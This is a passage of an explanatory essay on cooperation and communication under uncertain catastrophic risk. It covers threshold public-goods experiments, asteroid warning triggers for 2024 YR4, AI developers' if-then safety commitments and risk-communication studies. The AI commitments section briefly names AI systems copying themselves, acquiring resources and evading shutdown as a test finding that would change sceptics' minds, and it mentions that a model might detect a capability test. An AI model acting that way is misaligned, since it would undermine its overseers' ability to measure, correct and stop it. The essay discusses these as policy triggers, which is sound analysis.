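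| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. When the range was only ten chips wider, every group failed. The results in the first and last rows match those of 2012 exactly, so they probably come from the same groups, and the new evidence is in the three rows between them.

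The position of the line depends on the stakes. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, players could in theory sustain cooperation with a range up to 158 chips wide. An existential threat involves a much larger loss, so people who took all of it into account might cooperate despite great uncertainty. But a sceptic multiplies the loss by a small probability, and a government may count only the part that falls on its own citizens. Either can reduce the effective stakes enough to make holding back the better strategy.

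### Games with several rounds

Countries and companies can watch what others do and respond, which players in a single-round game cannot. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015) gave 180 students €40 each and put them in groups of six for ten rounds. Each player could contribute €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group's total was below the threshold at the end, every member lost 90% of their remaining money.

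One set of groups knew that the threshold was €120. Another knew only that it was a multiple of €20 between €0 and €240, with every value equally likely. A third set did not know the odds either. For these groups, one participant divided 52 balls among the 13 possible values in another room without knowing why, and the experimenters later drew the threshold from those balls. This condition is closest to deep uncertainty, because neither the players nor the experimenters knew how likely any value was.

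Groups contributed an average of €121 with a known threshold, €101 with known odds and €83 with unknown odds. The average with known odds was close to the €100 total that was best for a group, given that money spent on prevention is gone even if it works. The drop to €83 suggests that unknown odds reduce contributions further, but the evidence is weak because each condition had only ten groups. The difference between known and unknown odds was not statistically significant once Dannenberg and colleagues allowed for how each group had begun.

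When the odds were unknown, players' first-round contributions predicted what they went on to give, but the targets they proposed hardly did. The group that gave least overall, €26, had started with €6, and the one that gave most, €118, had started with €14. Afterwards, 40% of players facing unknown odds said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3% of those who knew the threshold. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that an early contribution signals commitment because it costs money. The correlation doesn't prove this, since generous groups would give more both at the start and later even if nobody paid attention to the first round.

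### Warnings that arrive halfway

Scientists may learn more about where a danger point lies as it gets closer, because an ecosystem or a part of the climate system sometimes recovers more slowly from small shocks before it tips. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether such warnings would restore cooperation. They used the same ten-round game with 240 people in 40 groups, this time in dollars. Some groups began with a threshold that could be anywhere from $0 to $240. After the fifth round, the experimenters unexpectedly told them that the range had narrowed.

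| What groups knew about the threshold | Average given | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–$240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $84–$156 after the warning | $109 | 40% |
| $108–$132 after the warning | $124 | 70% |

Groups gave significantly more after receiving the very precise warning. Success rose from 30% to 70%, but the rise was not statistically significant with only ten groups in each row. Even these groups took a large risk. They could have guaranteed their safety by giving $132, an average of $2 more per player than an equal share of $120, but only 20% of them gave that much.

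That experiment did not change the middle of the range. A real warning might also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this with 750 people in 150 groups of five in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026). Each player had 40 tokens. Some groups started out knowing only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was around 150. The table shows how many groups gave at least 150 tokens.

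| What groups knew about the threshold | Groups that gave at least 150 tokens |
|---|---|
| 150 throughout | 64% |
| 100–200 throughout | 28% |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | 28% |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | 36% |

Both warnings made groups give more in the second half, but neither significantly raised their chance of reaching 150 above that of groups who had faced the range of 100 to 200 from the start. This is partly because five players giving the maximum of four tokens for five rounds can add only 100, so a group that had given 50 by the halfway point could reach 150 only if every player gave the maximum in every remaining round. The 64% in the first row also suggests that better science may not be enough. Those groups knew they had to reach 150 tokens, three-quarters of everything the players had, and over a third of them still failed.

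When the threshold averaged 100 tokens, groups who knew only that it was between 50 and 150 gave about as much as groups who knew it was 100, contrary to the earlier studies. All the groups with a known threshold reached 100, compared with 80% of the others, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that this result differed because the range was narrower than in earlier games of this type. They calculate that a group facing this range did best by giving about 119 tokens, so the uncertainty was no reason for people who wanted to cooperate to give less.

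The size of the effect depends on the design. In the single-round games a wide range made catastrophe almost certain, while in the 2025 experiment groups facing an even wider range had a 42% chance of avoiding it. The players were students or online volunteers with equal resources and modest sums at stake, and they could trust the experimenter's account of the danger. Governments and companies differ in wealth, answer to voters or shareholders, and argue about what the danger is. Hurlstone and colleagues accept that nobody knows whether a range of 100 tokens corresponds to the real uncertainty about the climate. The experiments are good evidence that not knowing the danger point can undermine cooperation between people who all want to avoid it, but they can't show how large the effect would be in a particular negotiation.

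### Replacing the unknown point with an agreed one

If there is no clear natural threshold, the parties can choose one. A trigger is an observable condition that the parties agree in advance will set off a stated action. The 2°C limit in the Copenhagen Accord was a chosen threshold but not a trigger, because the countries did not agree on any action to take if warming approached or passed it.

An agreed line lacks the automatic penalty that made the known threshold so effective in the games, so the parties have to create one. Suppose the players facing a threshold between 100 and 200 chips had agreed to give 20 chips each, with a fine for anyone who gave fewer. If the other nine comply, the tenth does best by buying only her ten cheap chips. Skipping the expensive ones saves her €10, but she loses €0.50 in returns and accepts an extra risk worth €1.50, so she comes out €8 ahead. A fine of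 slightly more than €8 would remove her incentive to give less. Everyone would then be €14 better off than if nobody had given anything.

Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, as a real example. It restricts trade with countries that don't join. A country will want to join if it expects the others to do so and would lose more from the restrictions than it would gain by leaving the work to them. This incentive works even if nobody knows how much damage the ozone layer can take.

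A trigger can also help people who disagree about whether there is any danger. In the 2023 debate on AI, the median sceptic would have raised her estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if testers found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Suppose the catastrophe would cause a $100 trillion loss, and a measure costing $50 billion would reduce the risk by a tenth. She rejects the measure at 0.1%, when it is worth $10 billion to her, but would accept it at 1%, when it is worth $100 billion. She can therefore promise now to support it if testers make that finding. The worried person would rather act at once, but gains more from this promise than from another year of argument.

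Such a promise is reliable only if the sceptic will still want to keep it when the trigger is met. If she agreed only because she was sure testers would never make the finding, she will look for a way out when they do. The parties should therefore choose a condition that would change her mind, which makes a good trigger much like a good crux. Agreeing on a trigger also settles what evidence should change the plan. Russell Alexander asked that question about swine flu vaccination in 1976, and no one would answer it.

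### How the asteroid triggers worked in 2025

Astronomers and space agencies have the most developed triggers for any threat of this kind. The International Asteroid Warning Network connects observatories, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the space agencies that might have to deflect an asteroid. In 2017 the two groups agreed on three sets of trigger conditions.

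| Action | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 m | Any |
| Countries begin preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG begins planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |

Each number has a stated reason. The 1% figure is a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late. Preparation on the ground starts at 10% because by then astronomers can identify the strip of the Earth's surface where the asteroid might land. The 20-metre limit is low because an object about 18 metres across did unexpected damage in Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013. Missions have the longest horizon because agencies may need years to send a first spacecraft to study the asteroid before they try to deflect it.

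The asteroid 2024 YR4 was the first real test of the triggers. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs the events from interviews and some 900 emails. A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024, and the first calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. Three centres, one in the United States and two in Italy, calculate such probabilities independently. In late January, one put the chance at 0.5% while the others put it at 0.89% and 0.99%. By 27 January, all three put it above 1%.

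According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), the network began preparing its official notice only after the three centres agreed that the asteroid had passed the threshold. On 29 January it notified the United Nations, for the first time outside an exercise. The written procedure helped because a new US administration had taken office nine days earlier and its officials did not know the rules. The estimated probability of impact then kept rising, which was hard for the agencies to explain to the public. It peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, fell below 1% two days later and was 0.004% by 24 February.

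The rise was a normal result of better observations. At first, astronomers knew only that the asteroid would pass somewhere within a very large region that included the Earth. As observations shrank that region, the Earth filled a larger share of it, until the region no longer included the Earth at all. The director of the American centre had predicted in January that the figure might reach 4% or 5% before it fell. If the estimates are accurate, 99 out of 100 asteroids with a 1% chance of impact will miss. A trigger set that low will nearly always produce a false alarm, which is tolerable because it leads only to a notice and more observation.

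The asteroid probably met both conditions of the trigger for mission planning on 31 January, when its chance of impact was 1.3% and its estimated size was between 40 and 90 metres. SMPAG discussed it but decided that it was too early to act. It reached the same decision on 5 February and planned to look again by early May, when the asteroid would fade from view. Borzych notes that the thresholds are guidance and not binding. The agencies reasoned that a few months of observation would probably settle the matter and that they would lose little time by waiting.

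Waiting was a sensible risk, because the asteroid could do no harm before 2032 and new data were arriving every few days. But it left less time to prepare a mission, which the agencies might have regretted if the asteroid had been on course for the Earth. A NASA team later calculated that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could in theory have reached the asteroid in February 2027 to study it, but the team's leader said that nobody could prepare such a mission that quickly with current technology.

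Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon when it faded from view. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that further observations with the James Webb Space Telescope ruled that out too.

Asteroids are an unusually easy case for triggers. The probability of an impact is calculated from physics and public observations, no agency gains from hiding it, and precautions on Earth don't change it. Borzych expects two new telescopes to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers can find today. Governments may then get so many notices that they stop paying attention, or the network may have to raise the 1% threshold.

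### If-then commitments for AI

Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is the best-known proposal for similar triggers in AI. A developer commits in advance that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer will have certain protections in place or delay the model. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to stop users from getting that help and thieves from stealing the model. A developer gives up little by promising this if it doubts that such abilities will appear soon.

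Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published safety frameworks based on this idea. Their triggers are harder to observe than an asteroid's orbit. Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting it to perform the task, but a failure may mean only that they prompted it in the wrong way or that it detected the test. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could substantially help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, but it could no longer rule this out, so it adopted the stronger protections. Developers that do this will sometimes adopt protections they don't need.

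Another of Anthropic's thresholds applies if the company observes AI speeding up AI research or expects it to. On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

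On 10 November, in an amended filing for its public share offering, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on the overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". So the company and its assessor could agree that AI was accelerating research and still leave open whether past events had triggered the threshold.

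The distinction affects how well the trigger worked. If the doubling that METR measured is the kind of acceleration the threshold describes, Anthropic had probably reached the threshold before November and was late to say so. If progress on well-specified tasks exaggerates progress in general, the company acted before the acceleration happened, which is the purpose of a trigger based on expectations. Outsiders have little chance of settling the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason may be genuine, but the public still has to rely on the judgement of METR and Anthropic, and Anthropic has a large commercial interest in the answer.

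A trigger that includes expectations is harder to check than one based only on observations. Two honest forecasters can disagree about what next year's models will do, as the sceptics and the worried participants did in 2023. The asteroid network also acts on a forecast, but three centres have to calculate it separately from data that anyone can examine. AI developers could borrow part of this arrangement by naming in advance the tasks that count, the period they will compare against and the outside assessors who will decide. Anthropic's current training delay has no clear condition for ending, since it will continue until the company is satisfied with its own progress on safety.

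### Triggers that come too late, move or go unenforced

A trigger has to go off early enough for the response to be ready before the danger point. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every six months and the protections against it take a year to build. The ability will grow fourfold in that year, so the trigger must be no higher than a quarter of the dangerous level. If the ability starts doubling every three months, it will grow sixteenfold in a year, and the trigger must be no higher than a sixteenth. A developer that kept its trigger at a quarter would then have only six months to build protections that take a year. Acceleration of the kind METR reported is therefore a reason to set other triggers earlier.

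This calculation requires a guess about which level is dangerous. People who cannot agree on that could use the lowest level that any of them finds plausible, but then the trigger may go off so early that the sceptics refuse to honour it. The asteroid system avoids this by requiring little action at low thresholds and more at high ones. A developer might likewise report a weak sign of danger to outside assessors, tighten security after a stronger one, and stop training only after the strongest.

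Parties also revise their triggers. Some revisions are improvements, since a threshold written before anyone had seen the technology may measure the wrong thing, but others let a party drop a promise just as it becomes hard to keep. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the decision publicly.

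This clause resembles what the students did when they cut their contributions because others were giving little. It protects a careful developer from losing ground to a careless one without any benefit. But if every framework contained such a clause, the least careful developer could lower the standard for everyone. One safeguard would be a fixed delay before a looser trigger takes effect, so that nobody could escape a condition by rewriting it on the day it was met.

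SMPAG's decision not to begin planning did no harm, because its members wanted the same outcome and could all see the same data. An AI developer that ignores its own trigger may gain customers and a lead over its rivals, much as a player gained €8 by skipping the expensive chips. Without a penalty, the developer's commitment is closer to the students' pledges than to a known threshold, and most students facing an unknown threshold gave less than they had pledged. A regulator could fine the developer, or large customers could refuse to buy from it, but the penalty would have to exceed what the developer gains by carrying on.

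## How to tell people about an uncertain danger

A regulator will fine an AI developer, and a parliament will pay for a telescope, only if enough people outside the expert debate take the danger seriously. Most of these people will hear a sentence or two in the news and never read a forecast or a risk assessment. What they take from the news will depend on how they treat small probabilities, whom they trust and what they already believe about the hazard.

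### How people respond to a small chance of great harm

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new and how controllable each was. The ratings clustered into two factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and able to kill many people at once. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted governments to reduce it. Experts' ratings of risk followed annual deaths more closely. In a ranking of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, put nuclear power first and experts put it 20th.

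Advanced AI has most of the qualities that raise both factors. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* that AI causes great concern because people neither understand it nor feel in control of it. He compared this with the fear of flying, even though flying is safer than driving. Crash records show that people overestimate the danger of flying, but no such record exists for AI. People's dread of AI is therefore not evidence that they overestimate its danger, or that they judge it correctly.

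People who know the same odds can also react in opposite ways. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents. There, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents. The same split appeared in a second experiment, where the loss was $40 and the probability was always 1%, and it persisted through 50 rounds of practice.

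Suppose a precaution costs 20 cents and removes a 1% risk of losing $40. Its break-even probability is 0.5%, so everyone should buy it, but people who treat 1% as zero will refuse. At $2, the break-even probability is 5% and nobody should buy it, but some of the most worried people still will.

A warning can divide people who agree on the facts. When an official announces a 1% chance of disaster, some listeners conclude that it won't happen and others that it might happen to them. The two groups may then assume that they disagree about the evidence. Evidence that raises the estimate from 1% to 2% will not help much if the first group rounds both figures down to zero. A poll average can also hide the split. If half the public would pay nothing to prevent the disaster and half would pay too much, the public as a whole can look moderately concerned.

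*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, an insurance experiment with large sums of money, also found many people who would pay nothing and many who would pay surprisingly large amounts, so small stakes do not explain the result. When the experimenters left the odds vague, fewer people offered nothing and the rest offered more. Vague odds may therefore make an audience more willing to act, but that is a poor reason to withhold a known figure.

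Laboratory studies reported in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) suggest that people may refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below some threshold. This can be reasonable, because, as Kunreuther and Pauly point out in *Neglecting Disaster* (2004), finding out the true odds of a rare event may take more effort than the person expects it to be worth. Someone who ignores mirror bacteria, for example, may simply have better uses for their time than reading about them.

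Stating a risk for a longer period can lift it above the threshold below which people ignore it. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years. In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) think this could lead more people to buy flood insurance, but leave open whether the effect lasts. Both figures describe the same risk, so a communicator who gives only the one that suits a campaign is exploiting the threshold. It is fairer to give both and say how long the precaution would work.

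### Finding out what the audience needs to know

Experts who write warnings usually start from what they know, and may answer questions that nobody in the audience was asking. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed an alternative called the mental models method, which they set out in a 2002 book, *Risk Communication*. A mental model is a person's working idea of how a hazard causes harm. The method has five steps:

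1. Researchers and experts draw a diagram of the events that lead to harm, showing which decisions could change them.
2. Interviewers ask members of the audience open questions, such as "Tell me about radon", and follow up on whatever people mention. Leading questions would put the experts' ideas into their heads. Twenty or thirty interviews usually reveal most of the common beliefs.
3. The researchers use a questionnaire to find out how common each belief is in a larger sample.
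4. They compare these beliefs with the diagram, pick out the gaps and mistakes that would change someone's decision, and write a message that deals with those.
5. They test the draft on new readers, have experts check its accuracy and revise it.

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. It decays within days, and better ventilation can solve the problem, but some people said in interviews that it contaminates a house permanently. Someone who believes this has little reason to test, since a bad result would only mean that the house was ruined. A leaflet that gave the exact cancer risk but did not correct this mistake might frighten readers without leading them to act.

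The method is harder to use for a speculative threat because experts disagree about the diagram itself. For mirror bacteria, they could draw a chain from building a cell, through its escape and survival in the wild, to infection that no countermeasure stops. Ellington expects that the bacteria would not survive in the wild, while Glass fears that no countermeasure would stop the infection. The diagram can mark both links as disputed, so readers learn more from it than from a statement that scientists disagree.

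What to include depends on the decision the audience has to make. A clerk at a company that sells mirror DNA needs to know which orders to hold and whom to call, and could do this well without an estimate of the danger. A legislator voting on a ban needs to know that chemists can make mirror drugs without a living mirror cell. If interviews showed that legislators believed otherwise, correcting that mistake would probably affect the vote more than another paragraph about extinction.

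### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Scientists often leave out their uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the fullest test of this fear, in five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows their average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

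| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to either kind of trust, while the verbal statement lowered both. When van der Bles and colleagues combined the results of their four online experiments, they found that the range slightly reduced trust in the number, but the verbal statement reduced it three to four times as much. The verbal statement may have lowered trust more because it was less informative. Readers learned from it only that the figure could be higher or lower and had to guess by how much, while the range showed that the figure was unlikely to be wrong by more than about 5%.

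The wording also mattered. In another experiment, articles that gave only a range significantly reduced trust in the figure, but articles that gave a number with a range did not. Adding the word "estimated" did no harm, but it didn't make people see the number as less certain. In an experiment on immigration, people who disliked immigration trusted the official figures less, but they did not react differently to a statement of uncertainty. In another study, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website answered questions about an article reporting that unemployment had risen to 3.9%. Readers who also saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1% noticed the uncertainty and trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

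All these numbers described the present or the past, and statisticians had calculated the ranges from data, whereas estimates of an AI catastrophe are judgements about the future. The widest range in the unemployment articles ran from 17,000 to 215,000, a factor of about 13. In the 2023 debate, the concerned group's final median was 167 times the sceptics'. Readers might reasonably lose trust in a figure that could be off by that much. The experiments are therefore good evidence against hiding uncertainty about measured facts, but only weak evidence about how people would react to such a wide range.

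The case for numbers over words is stronger, because people interpret words such as "unlikely" very differently. Broad and Metz write that scientists consider the threat of a pandemic that would wipe out most human life "low, if not zero". As an example, they cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic at one in 30 over the next century. Assuming the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth about $330 billion if Ord is right, and nothing if the risk is zero. A reader who remembers only the words will not know which estimate to believe.

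### Whether a statement of consensus changes minds

A consensus message tells people what share of experts agree on a claim. The best known is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Its supporters, led by the psychologist Sander van der Linden, argue that learning about the consensus works as a gateway, making people more convinced and more worried themselves, and then more supportive of action.

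The legal scholar Dan Kahan objected to this in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017). In his reanalysis of an experiment that van der Linden and colleagues had published in 2015, people who saw the message did not differ significantly from a control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. Van der Linden and colleagues replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that the message had directly changed key beliefs and indirectly raised support for action. They backed this with a large replication.

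The two sides can disagree about the same data because an indirect effect is calculated by multiplying two steps. Suppose a message raises people's estimate of the consensus by 10 percentage points, and people whose estimates are 10 points higher tend to score 0.2 points higher on support for climate policy. The estimated indirect effect of the message is then 0.2 points. But the experiment tests only the first step, and the second is a correlation. People may believe that more scientists agree with them because they already favour climate policy, in which case raising their estimate would not increase their support. Comparing support directly with that of the control group avoids this problem, but it takes a large sample to detect a small effect.

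*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) made that comparison with 10,527 people. Before seeing any message, they estimated on average that about 85% of scientists agreed. The table shows how much the 97% message changed each answer, in standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary between people).

| Answer | Effect of the message |
|---|---|
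| Share of scientists who agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 means the average person who saw the message gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the control group. The figure for support for public action is about 51%, barely above the 50% that would mean no effect. Reading the message once corrected a factual mistake but did little to change what people wanted governments to do.

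Kahan also argues more generally that people reject scientific claims on divisive subjects because they tend to believe what their political or cultural group believes, so a message about consensus may sound like a slogan from the other side. If so, the people most hostile to climate science should resist such messages most. In the 27 countries, people on the political right and those who distrusted climate scientists changed their estimates of the consensus at least as much as others, mainly because theirs had been further from the truth. This counts against Kahan's view, although the participants came from social media and two-thirds had university degrees. The results fit his doubts about policy support better. Kahan and Carpenter point out in *Reply to ‘Culture versus cognition is a false dilemma’* that they and van der Linden's team agree that the question needs more studies outside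 the laboratory.

The 27-country study tested a second message, which added that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis. Adding this made no difference to worry, support for action or belief that climate change is a crisis. One possible reason is that 88% leaves enough dissent to weaken the message. Another is that participants had already guessed 84%, so the message had little to correct.

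### What to say when experts are split

Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, so no message can honestly present a consensus on the size of the danger. A campaigner could quote the 77% of respondents in Severin Field's survey who thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while a company could quote the 43% who thought those risks were overstated. Both figures would be accurate, but either one alone would mislead the audience about what the respondents believed. The figure would also depend on which experts were asked, since the groups that researchers have questioned about extinction gave very different answers.

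A more honest message would give the range of views, the reasons for them and what would change them. For example:

> Experts disagree about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In a 2023 debate between people chosen for their opposing views, the typical sceptic put the chance near 0.1% and the typical worried participant near 20%. The sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group thought nobody knows how to make very capable AI pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics said they would raise their estimates about tenfold if tests showed that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

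Without the phrase about how the participants were chosen, readers might assume that experts divide equally between 0.1% and 20%. The last sentence gives readers something to look for in the news. If experts agree on a measure, the message can begin with that. For example, the experts who ranked AI risks in 2025 mostly held developers responsible for dealing with them. A consensus message could report this without suggesting that the experts agreed about the odds.

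Such candour may reduce trust, because people trust sources less when they contradict each other. *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies comparing two sources who gave conflicting estimates with two who gave the same vague estimate. People found the conflicting sources less credible, even though both pairs provided equivalent information.

In *Conflictive Uncertainty* (2025), Zhu, Shou and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 adults. Some read two bloggers who both put the chance of a good result, such as a medicine working, at 30% to 70%. Others read one blogger who said 30% and another who said 70%. On average, participants rated the credibility of the agreeing bloggers at 41 out of 100 and that of the conflicting bloggers at 24. Participants also said what precise probability they would accept in exchange for the uncertain one. They accepted 45% on average when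 the bloggers agreed and 38% when they conflicted, although the midpoint was 50% in both cases.

In a second experiment with 195 people, Zhu and colleagues varied who the sources were. Doctors who contradicted each other scored 51, bloggers who agreed scored 49, and politicians who contradicted each other scored only 26. About a third of participants did not rate the conflicting sources any lower, and these people tended to be more trusting in general. In a third experiment, restoring the sources' credibility reduced the harm that conflict did to people's preferences. So experts may be able to disagree openly without losing their audience if people already have good reason to trust them.

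Smithson found that people clearly preferred vague sources to conflicting ones when the outcome was good, but were almost evenly split when it was bad. Since an existential threat is a bad outcome, disagreement may damage experts' reputations more than it reduces people's willingness to act. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports that participants strongly avoided conflicting estimates only when they could choose an equivalent vague range instead. Without that choice, they treated conflicting estimates of 25% and 75% much like a range of 25% to 75%. But Zhu and colleagues' first experiment found a difference even though each person saw only one kind of information, so it is unsettled whether the effect depends on being able to choose between them.

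If two biologists are each unsure whether the chance of a catastrophe is 30% or 70%, they can accurately give the public a joint range. But if one is confident of 30% and the other of 70%, a joint range hides their disagreement, and the public will feel deceived when the disagreement comes out. They could instead publish one document, signed by both, that sets out each view and the reasons for it. This might show readers that the biologists disagree in good faith, though the experiments on conflict have not tested it.

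Journalists also have to decide how to describe a dissenter. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 320 people in three samples read short news articles where one scientist made a claim and another disputed it. Readers trusted the original scientist more when the dissenter worked in a different field. Among students, trust was also slightly higher when the dissenter had something to gain, such as a job with a company selling a rival product. Readers in the other two samples hardly reacted to such interests. Every article included a dissenter, so the experiments can't show how much dissent itself lowers trust. They suggest that reporters should state a critic's field plainly, and that disclosing a financial interest in a few words may not be enough. This applies both to people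 who warn about AI and to people who dismiss the danger, since many on both sides work for AI companies or for groups that campaign about them.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

Warnings about unlikely disasters, like the asteroid network's notices, will usually be false alarms. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith use the fable to show why such warnings can still be worth giving. If losing the flock is ten times as bad as having to run to the field, the boy should call for help whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf. Up to 90% of his calls could then be false, but the villagers stopped responding to him after two false alarms.

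*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) analysed the choices of 354 students who managed a town's roads in a computer game lasting 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the two choices broke even at a 20% chance of freezing. Most players received advice from a decision aid, which the experimenters set to recommend salting at different probabilities of freezing. In the table, a compliance score of 1 means that players' choices matched the advice no more often than the choices of players who never saw it.

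| Aid advises salt at or above | Share of warnings that were false | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Players trusted the aid more when it gave fewer false alarms, but the aid that warned least often had no influence on their decisions, perhaps because it missed too many freezing nights. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly improve results for players who saw only advice. Telling players the probability worked better. With the threshold at 20%, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost from $1,050 a night to $991, compared with $920 for perfect choices.

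Giving people a probability without advice can backfire, however. In an earlier version of the game, the break-even probability was 17%. When the chance of frost was only slightly higher, players who saw the probability salted less often than players who saw only a temperature forecast. They apparently thought a chance of about one in five was too small to act on. Players did best when they received both the probability and a recommendation.

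A warning about an existential threat should state the chance of it happening, the recommended action, and why such a small chance justifies that action. For an asteroid, the warning might state that the chance of impact is 1 in 100, that astronomers will probably rule out an impact within months, and that the public need do nothing while astronomers keep watching. When the risk then falls to zero, people can see that the system worked as expected.

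The game has limits as a guide to such threats. Between half and two-thirds of its warnings were false, compared with the 99% expected at the asteroid network's threshold. Players also learned from 60 nights of feedback, and nobody will get that much practice with engineered pandemics. One major false alarm may also do more harm than many minor ones, as the CDC discovered after 1976.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

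Some critics object to warnings about extinction from AI even when the warnings are accurate about how uncertain the danger is. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". On this view, talking about extinction draws attention away from biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant read five headlines about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

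In the two experiments that asked about capability, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. The exception was the second experiment, where the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction.

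This is good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't make people stop worrying about another, at least not straight away. But the critics' complaint is partly about institutions with limited time and space, such as parliamentary committees and newspapers. To test whether discussion of extinction crowds out other subjects there, researchers would have to track hearings, budgets and coverage over several years.

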